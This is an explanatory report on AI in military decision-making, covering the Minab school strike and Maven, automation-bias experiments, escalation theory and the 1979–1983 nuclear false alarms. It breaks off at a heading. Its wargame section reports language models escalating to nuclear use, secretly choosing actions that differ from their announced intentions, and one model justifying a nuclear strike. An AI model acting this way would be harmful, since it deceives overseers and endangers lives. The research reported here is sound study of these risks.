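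Other checks also failed. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review would have included mapping nearby civilians, but it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

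The evidence that outdated intelligence led to the strike is strong, because several news organisations reached that conclusion and satellite images support it. However, their accounts of what happened inside the military come largely from anonymous officials, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newsroom. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Pentagon leaders did not intend to release the full investigation before the 3 November elections. The administration had not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

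Reports of the death toll also differ. Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

### What role AI had

People had classified the school as a military site years earlier, and there is no public evidence that AI identified it as one. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the uncorrected record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Software may therefore have helped to put the school near the top of the target list.

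The same officials said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. That would be a form of automation bias, in which people assume nothing is wrong because they see no warning. It was unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

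Another account suggests almost the opposite failure, in which the software worked but people overruled it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that officers seeking "expediency" had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from the one CENTCOM's staff were watching. The investigation's full report might settle this.

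Early reports mostly cleared AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) likewise blames the people who gather intelligence and build target lists in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's account came six months later from officials directly involved in the investigation, so it deserves more weight on how staff used Maven. But these officials may also have an interest in blaming software, since their colleagues failed to update a database.

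No one can know whether the United States would have struck the school without Maven. The wrong record would still have existed, but a slower process might have produced a shorter target list for the first day and would have given someone more chances to notice the playground.

Speed had a military purpose. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a mobile missile launcher may be gone an hour after a drone finds it. But the naval compound in Minab had been in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked it again weeks before the attack. The deadline came from the decision to hit so many targets at once, and the school, at least, did not need a hurried review.

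### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, discussed human approval at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research organisations and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir. They mainly argued about how to judge human control.

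Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted tests, under realistic time pressure, of whether operators can interrupt the system and whether investigators can trace its decisions.

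Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that statistical software can give a very different answer after a small change in the data. A reviewer who has seen it handle one case correctly therefore can't assume it will do so in a similar case. He also said that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached its recommendation.

The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when the Army squad leader Nick Ellison saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A reviewer who sees only a label and coordinates has the same authority to stop an attack as Ellison did, but has no evidence like the man's panic to contradict the obvious interpretation.

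Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming AI for every problem. If commanders decide in advance to accept a certain number of civilian deaths, he said, the machine works within a limit people set. More time for review would not change that limit.

### Experiments with machine recommendations

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot disagrees with their targeting decisions. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their answer. The advice was random, but when it contradicted the volunteers, they switched most of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

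This is good evidence that people can give up a correct judgement for worthless advice. But the task was deliberately confusing and no lives were at stake, so the experiment doesn't show how often a trained targeting officer would make the same mistake. The volunteers also had no record of the robot's past performance, while officers usually work with a system for months.

In an experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most likely to defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the machine. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

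The sample is large, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not officers under pressure. If the pattern holds in a headquarters, a short introductory course might make staff trust AI more without making them much better at spotting errors.

The US Air Force has tested software recommendations in a more realistic setting, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. Military staff and software both proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft should respond to a threat. After a 2025 trial, Major General Robert Claude said the software had produced ten plans in roughly ten seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that the software's plans weren't necessarily viable.

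Results from a later trial were much better. The Air Force reported that software worked up to 90 percent faster than people and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The comparison favours the software because the 97 percent figure is for the best tool, and the Air Force was judging a technology it wants to use. Still, the improvement is a good reason not to assume that fast plans are bad.

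These trials mainly measured the quality of the plans. The concern about human approval is that reviewers may miss the bad ones. When 97 percent of plans are valid, a reviewer sees about 32 valid plans for every invalid one. After approving that many in a row, the reviewer may hardly look at the next. To measure this, the Air Force would have to mix faulty plans in with good ones and count how many of the faulty ones reviewers reject.

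### Whether software can catch mistakes

The best argument for AI in targeting is that it could have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Software can repeat such checks for thousands of sites without fatigue. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

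This is plausible for sites with a public record, but the person didn't say how many errors were caught or missed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports a recent test in which one current language model marked the school as a target in 69 percent of trials using recent satellite photographs. This casts doubt on the idea that any capable AI would have recognised the school, although the test doesn't show that any such model contributed to the strike.

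The benefit also depends on what reviewers do when the software raises no flag. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are mislabeled, reviewers working without the software find 60 percent of such errors, and reviewers always confirm an error that the software flags.

| How the team works | Errors found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| People review every target without software | 6 |
| Software flags 8 errors, and people still review the other targets | About 9 |
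| Software flags 8 errors, and people review only the flags | 8 |
| Software flags 5 errors, and people review only the flags | 5 |

Good software helps whether or not people keep checking the targets themselves, but mediocre software makes the result worse if they stop. False alarms are a smaller problem here than for a radar. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct targets, that adds about 50 cases. Checking all the flags at half an hour each takes about 29 hours of work, which three people could finish in a day.

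The Pentagon could find out which row describes Maven by giving teams a list of real sites with known errors hidden among them. Some teams would use the software and others would not, all with the same deadline. The results would need to include the errors that nobody caught and the time each team took. A low rejection rate alone would not be enough evidence, because operators may approve nearly everything either when the recommendations are excellent or when they have stopped reading them.

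The Pentagon would also need to check what its missiles hit. At the hearing, Feldstein asked how far it was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident, which current law does not specifically require. Collecting that information may have become harder. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

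## Whether fast machines escalate a crisis

Software such as Maven speeds up one side's planning. In a standoff at sea or along a border, however, both sides may have automated weapons within range of each other, and each side's machines then react to the other's. Some researchers fear that this could turn an accident into a war before anyone had time to stop it. Nobody has publicly documented this in combat, so the evidence comes from theory, a stock market crash and simulations. That evidence makes a sudden local clash plausible, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the clash would grow into a major war.

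### The escalation argument

The fullest version of the argument comes from Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, favour a ban on autonomous weapons. Scharre describes a similar danger, as does Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, who also gives reasons to doubt it. The argument has four steps:

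1. Faster systems win engagements, so each side delegates more decisions to machines.
2. When the two sides' systems meet, they interact in ways that neither side has tested.
3. The exchange is too fast for people to stop.
4. A small clash therefore grows into a larger one.

Speed wins some engagements. Scharre compares it to a gunslinger's advantage, and expects armed forces to automate wherever shooting a split second sooner makes survival much more likely. This reasoning applies more to missile defence and close dogfights than to long-range combat.

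Armed forces may hesitate to delegate decisions to machines even where speed gives an advantage. Horowitz says that leaders want to keep control over escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work. He says the fear that testers can't fully validate AI is a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military. But he expects periods of hype, in which people think a new technology works better than it does. The danger may therefore be greatest in the first years after an armed force deploys a system, before its operators have seen it fail.

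The claim about untested interactions is stronger, because each side can test its own software but not against its opponent's secret software. Altmann and Sauer imagine two drone swarms close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack. If one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counterattacks, the other swarm faces a real attack.

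Two programs can produce an absurd result even when each follows a simple rule. Altmann and Sauer report that in 2011 the pricing software of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. If one program always matches its competitor's price and the other always charges 25 percent more, the price of a $100 book passes $23.7 million after 56 rounds.

Weapons could follow a similar pattern. Suppose each side's software answers a salvo within two seconds by firing twice as many missiles. One accidental launch leads to salvos of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 within ten seconds. An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand the situation is too late. But if the software fires half as many missiles as it detects, an accidental salvo of 8 leads only to salvos of 4, 2 and 1. Whether the clash grows depends on the rules of engagement as well as on speed.

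More time gives people a chance to correct a mistake, but they may not take it. Altmann and Sauer note that people could double-check false alarms in the Cold War because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Yet the crew of the Vincennes had about seven minutes and still shot down an airliner.

Horowitz describes how machines could also escalate a clash by putting pressure on leaders, even if people make the final decision. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. Leaders who fear a sudden defeat might plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to use them. But Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not necessarily lead to nuclear use. The risk is higher if a country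 uses the same command systems for its nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack on one could look like an attack on the other.

### The 2010 stock market crash

Writers often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and about $1 trillion in market value disappeared within minutes. Altmann and Sauer say high-speed trading programs played an essential role. Falling prices led programs to sell, which pushed prices down further. No trader planned the crash, and no firm could have predicted it by testing only its own program.

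The market also had an automatic safeguard that paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at extreme prices. Altmann and Sauer add that small crashes and interventions still happen daily.

A military flash crash would be worse than a financial one in two respects. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but war has no equivalent authority, and a side whose weapons pause while the other side's keep firing may lose the battle. An exchange can also cancel trades afterward, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. However, a trading program can place thousands of orders a second at little cost, while a ship carries a limited number of missiles and each takes time to arrive. The financial crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can surprise their owners,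 but it is weak evidence of how often weapons would do so.

An armed force can still build a halt into its own weapons. Suppose that in the example above each side's software may fire only four missiles before a person has to renew its permission. The accident then leads to eight missiles in total instead of 63. A cap on all firing would leave a ship exposed to a large attack, so a navy could cap only counterattacks and let defensive guns keep shooting at incoming missiles.

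### The case for removing human approval

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole OODA loop runs at human speed, however quickly software gathers the data. An opponent that removes human approval could be faster by orders of magnitude, which would make human review a disadvantage as well as a safeguard.

The article makes this case mainly for cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker of the average time from when a software flaw is disclosed to the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. If attackers need only hours, a defender who waits for a person to review every fix may be too late.

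This is a good argument for automatic repairs, because engineers can usually reverse a bad repair. The argument is weaker for weapons, and the article itself says that armed forces should not rush to full autonomy in lethal decisions. Cyber defenders also face attacks every day, so they can learn from their software's mistakes much faster than a navy that has not fought a major battle for decades.

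The article also discusses what a human reviewer adds. The software saves little time if the reviewer repeats its work, but the review offers little protection otherwise. However, a reviewer can also check information the software doesn't have, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft.

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer quote him as adding that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". How much authority the United States delegated would then depend partly on what the competitor did.

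### Delegation as a two-player game

Game theory can make this dependence clearer. Two countries each decide whether to require human approval before firing or let machines decide. The numbers in the table are invented scores for how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

| This country's choice | Opponent keeps approval | Opponent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 1 |
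| Delegate | 4 | 2 |

Delegating raises a side's score from 3 to 4 if the opponent keeps approval, and from 1 to 2 if the opponent delegates. Delegation is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The opponent reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides delegate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by keeping approval.

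Now suppose that a country that delegates alone scores only 2.5 instead of 4. If the opponent keeps approval, the best response is to keep it too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If the opponent delegates, the best response is still to delegate. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual delegation, and each country's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If *p* is the probability that the opponent keeps approval, then:

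expected score from keeping approval = 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

expected score from delegating = 2.5*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*)

A country scores higher by keeping human approval when *p*, the probability that its opponent shows restraint, is above two-thirds. A country that thinks its opponent is 60 percent likely to show restraint will therefore delegate, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint.

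### What decides between the two games

The advantage of delegating alone depends on the weapon. If a few seconds decide whether a ship survives, the score may well be close to 4. If the weapons take ten minutes to arrive, removing a five-second approval step gains little.

The risk of accidents reduces the advantage of delegating. Suppose delegating alone gives a score of 4 when it works, but has a 10 percent chance of starting an unwanted war with a score of −11. The average is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11 = 2.5, which turns the first game into the second. The hype that Horowitz describes could be dangerous because it may lead leaders to underestimate the chance of an accident and think they are still playing the first game.

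A country with sturdier forces loses less by being slower than its opponent. If a country scores 1.5 instead of 1 when it keeps human approval and its opponent delegates, the trust needed in the second game falls from two-thirds to one-half. Dispersed aircraft and spare command posts can therefore make restraint easier even if they don't speed up decisions.

Verification can change how much a country trusts its opponent. Suppose a country initially thinks its opponent is equally likely to keep human approval or to delegate decisions to machines. If an inspection always clears an honest opponent and catches half of the cheats, a clean result would raise the country's confidence that its opponent has kept human approval from one-half to two-thirds. In this example, the inspection would have to do only slightly better than that to make restraint worthwhile.

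Even that may be hard to achieve. Altmann and Sauer explain that an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one, since the only difference may be a software setting. Governments would not want to show their weapons' software to an opponent, and they could change the setting back within minutes of an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest fitting weapons with a "glass box", a secure recorder of the data exchanged between the weapon and its operators. After a suspected violation, an international body could ask for the encrypted records. This could deter cheating, but it would not warn a country that its opponent was about to switch to automatic firing.

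In the first game, trust alone does not secure restraint, because a country that is certain of its opponent's restraint still gains by delegating. Restraint could survive if the countries face the choice repeatedly. A country that delegates first gains one point once, but loses one point in every later round if its opponent responds by delegating too. The threat of that response works only if the opponent notices the delegation and the first round does not decide the war.

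Some precautions do not require trust. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran on how American drones and uncrewed vessels could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them or agreed and then cheated. A rule that keeps a drone from ramming another vessel can help the drone's owner whatever the other side does, but the value of making a weapon wait for permission while missiles are approaching depends on what the other side does.

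### RAND's wargame

RAND tested these ideas with human players in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them. They changed the level of autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

This suggests a problem that the two-player game leaves out. A commander who does not want a fight may still switch to automatic firing to make a threat more convincing. But automatic firing also removes the chance to reconsider, and an opponent who cannot see the setting may miss the signal. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. For example, software may register a ship that turns away slowly as just another track within missile range.

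RAND called the study exploratory. Its finding about speed comes from one wargame, in which the designers had to decide how fast future systems would act and what would happen when those systems met. The result helps identify a way escalation could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent simulations replace the human players with language models, so researchers can easily repeat a crisis many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model control all eight fictional countries in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran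 each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

Each action received an escalation score, ranging from −2 for de-escalation through 12 for non-violent escalation and 28 for violence to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs, the score rose by more than 50 percent in a single turn.

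Most models rarely used nuclear weapons, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. But nuclear use made up about 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its justification for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is still good evidence that training can strongly affect how a model behaves in a crisis.

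Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

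The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 14 games per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself. The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 therefore means two games. In both, the model chose a less extreme action, but a random accident built into the rules raised it to all-out war. The opponent could see the action but not that it was an accident. Accidents in this simulation could only make an action more severe, so the rules made escalation more likely.

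No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. The deadlines also limited the number of turns without forcing the model to decide faster. The result suggests that a model may take greater risks when it is about to lose, which is different from two fast systems escalating before people can react.

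### Why simulations are not forecasts

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a small set of wargames. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

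League and Dawson suggest that models may escalate because of the goals in a game rather than a general tendency to do so. They say they cannot confirm this because they ran each version only a few times. Their games also let players invent moves, while Payne's had players pick from a list. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model, changing the goals and the format of the moves separately.

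Running a model more times would not by itself remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, apparently because the model was repeating history instead of responding to the situation. Similarly, Rivera and colleagues suggest that a model might choose nuclear escalation because its training data contains so much about it.

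Human players can provide a useful comparison. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of that knowledge.

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues tested machine speed directly, because their models took turns and nobody was trying to intervene. A direct test would let two separately built systems interact in real time, give human supervisors different amounts of time to stop them, and count how often an accident escalated. It would also need realistic limits on ammunition, travel and communication, whereas Rivera and colleagues assumed that every action happened without delay.

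### Why a clash may stay small

Leaders may find it easier to ignore a destroyed drone than a dead crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. A clash between uncrewed systems could therefore end in a diplomatic protest rather than further attacks.

Uncrewed systems may make clashes more common, even if each clash is less likely to lead to war. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones, and Altmann and Sauer argue that governments take more military risks when their own soldiers are safe. If a rivalry goes from two clashes a year to ten, and the chance that each one leads to war falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the yearly risk of war stays at about 10 percent. No public data are good enough to estimate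 either change.

Logistics also slow a war down. Suppose an air force needs six hours to refuel and rearm its aircraft, two hours to fly to the target and back, and two hours to plan and approve the next attack. If software cuts planning and approval to a few seconds, the cycle falls from ten hours to about eight. That allows 25 percent more attacks, which is valuable but far from machine speed, because the aircraft still need fuel, bombs, maintenance and, if they are crewed, rested crews.

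The clash that Altmann and Sauer describe could still happen despite these delays, because the weapons are already loaded and within range, but the delays limit how long it can continue. In the example with doubling salvos, two ships with 40 missiles each would run out after twelve seconds. Other ships nearby could join in, but a larger attack would usually require new orders and hours of movement, which would give leaders time to decide whether to continue.

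In those hours, each government would need to know whether the first shot was an accident. The side that fired it could explain over a hotline and offer the weapon's glass-box records as evidence. The other side, which might have just lost a ship, would have to decide whether to believe its opponent's records.

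## The 1983 nuclear false alarm and warning systems today

A government may have hours to find out what happened after a clash between ships, but only minutes after a nuclear warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. American warning systems had produced similar false alarms in 1979 and 1980. China and the United States have since agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this offers little protection if the people deciding have no time or evidence to question a warning.

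### What Petrov knew

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on the night shift in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring Oko, a satellite system designed to detect the heat of American missile launches. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and his screen displayed the word "launch". The computer reported one missile, then four more. Tension was already extreme because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77*, 2017). Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL.

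Petrov reported a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says his main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak at first because the radars could not have detected the missiles until several minutes later, so Petrov had to judge the alarm before anything could confirm it. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

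Specialists disagree about how close the false alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov could not fire anything himself. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Some analysts think Soviet leaders, told of an attack with only minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Others argue that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb a first strike before retaliating. On this view, the leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command to prepare their forces, and would have launched only after sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

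The second view better fits what is known about Soviet procedures, but procedures can't show how leaders would have behaved when frightened. In either view, Petrov's report made a disastrous mistake less likely.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. Many accounts say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live displays, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Radar sites reported no missiles, and relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start,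 according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the alarms minute by minute. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

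The alert lasted 33 minutes, even though the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the command centres were seeing different numbers. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting 2s into a message that normally reported zero missiles. The alarm returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault.

### How many minutes a leader has

Before a leader can decide how to respond, sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to assess whether the warning is real, and someone has to reach the leader and explain. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile can take much less.

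According to the National Security Archive, American satellites built in the 1960s and 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning. Of the radars built in that period, the main ones against land-based missiles gave about 15 minutes, and an early network against submarine-launched missiles gave 3 to 7. Assessment times varied widely in June 1980. On 3 June, NORAD took about 29 minutes to formally find that there was no attack, although it had informally given the all-clear after 3. On 6 June, the formal finding took under 4 minutes.

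The table assumes 3 minutes for assessment, 2 for briefing the leader, and 5 for sending an order and launching missiles before they are hit. The last two figures are illustrative.

| Missile and first sensor | Warning | Assessment, briefing and launch | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, seen by satellite | 25–30 minutes | 10 minutes | 15–20 minutes |
| Land-based, seen only by radar | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
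| Submarine-launched, seen by early radar | 3–7 minutes | 10 minutes | None |

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by Robert Gates quoted by the National Security Archive. An aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 seems to fit the June date better, because the fault that month filled the counts with 2s.

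Submarine missiles leave even less time. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The warning came from a radar that had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

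Newer sensors and computers can speed up detection and assessment. They can't lengthen a ballistic missile's flight, which depends mainly on distance and trajectory.

### Weapons and attacks that shorten the warning

A stealthy cruise missile can reduce warning time even though it is slow. Its small engine gives off far less heat than a large rocket, so satellites designed to spot rocket launches may miss it. It also flies low enough to stay below a ground radar's horizon until it is close. At 250 metres per second, it takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 km, but if a ground radar first detects it 40 km away, the defender has 160 seconds.

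A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on a rocket, which satellites can see, then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn. A ground radar can first detect a glider at a height of 50 km when it is about 900 km away, which leaves three minutes of warning if it flies at 5 km per second. The radar can detect a ballistic warhead 1,000 km up from about 4,100 km away, which leaves nearly ten minutes at 7 km per second. The glider's turns also make its target hard to predict, so officers may know early that something is coming but not whether it is heading for a missile base or the capital.

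An attack on the sensors can have a similar effect. In the table, losing the satellites cuts the time to decide about land-based missiles from 15–20 minutes to 5. It also removes a cross-check, since satellites detect a rocket's heat while radars track the object itself. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many ground sensors and command posts early in an attack.

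When a satellite goes silent, it may be unclear whether it broke down or an enemy disabled it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the experts' warning about a related hypothetical scenario, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and one government has minutes to decide whether the other attacked it.

### Why most alarms would be false

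Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and other events, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. None of these conferences concerned an actual attack.

Suppose that 78 harmless detections a year need a serious assessment, and that a computer wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of them as an attack. Suppose also that it never misses a real attack, and that one occurs on average every 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years the computer would wrongly confirm about 7.8 attacks and correctly confirm one:

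probability that a confirmed attack is real = 1 ÷ (1 + 7.8) ≈ 11 percent

The computer correctly dismisses about 99.99 percent of harmless detections, yet almost nine out of ten of the attacks it reports are false. If a second sensor also never misses an attack and repeats only one in 100 of the computer's errors, the probability that an attack is real when both report it rises to about 93 percent. That holds only if the two fail independently, and a fault in a computer that handles data from both could make both report the same false attack.

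The assumed frequency of attacks is a guess, and it changes with politics. If a crisis makes an attack ten times as likely, the probability that an attack is real, given only the computer's confirmation, rises from 11 to about 56 percent. Leaders would have better reason to believe the warning, but it would still be wrong almost half the time.

Testing can't easily establish such a low error rate either. At 78 detections a year, engineers would need about 385 years without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Simulations would be quicker, but they might leave out something like the sunlight that caused Oko's false alarm.

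### AI in sensing, advising and launching

AI could help warning systems distinguish a rocket from a reflection when they detect a flash. Computers already did this in 1983, so the risk of a false alarm does not depend on modern machine learning. A classifier would have to learn from missile tests and simulations, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack.

An advisory AI could combine the sensor data into one assessment and suggest responses. Like Maven, it could strongly influence the decision without the authority to make it.

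Giving a machine launch authority would remove the president's decision. The Soviet Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, came close to doing this. The Soviet Union feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could act under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

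Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic and did not need AI. It kept people in the loop, although they would have had little information and no superior to ask. It could have reduced the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, because leaders who expected retaliation to follow their deaths would have had less reason to rush. But if communications failed during a limited nuclear war, the same design could turn it into a much larger war. It is hard to establish from public sources whether Perimeter operates today, and in what form.

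### Promises to keep people in control

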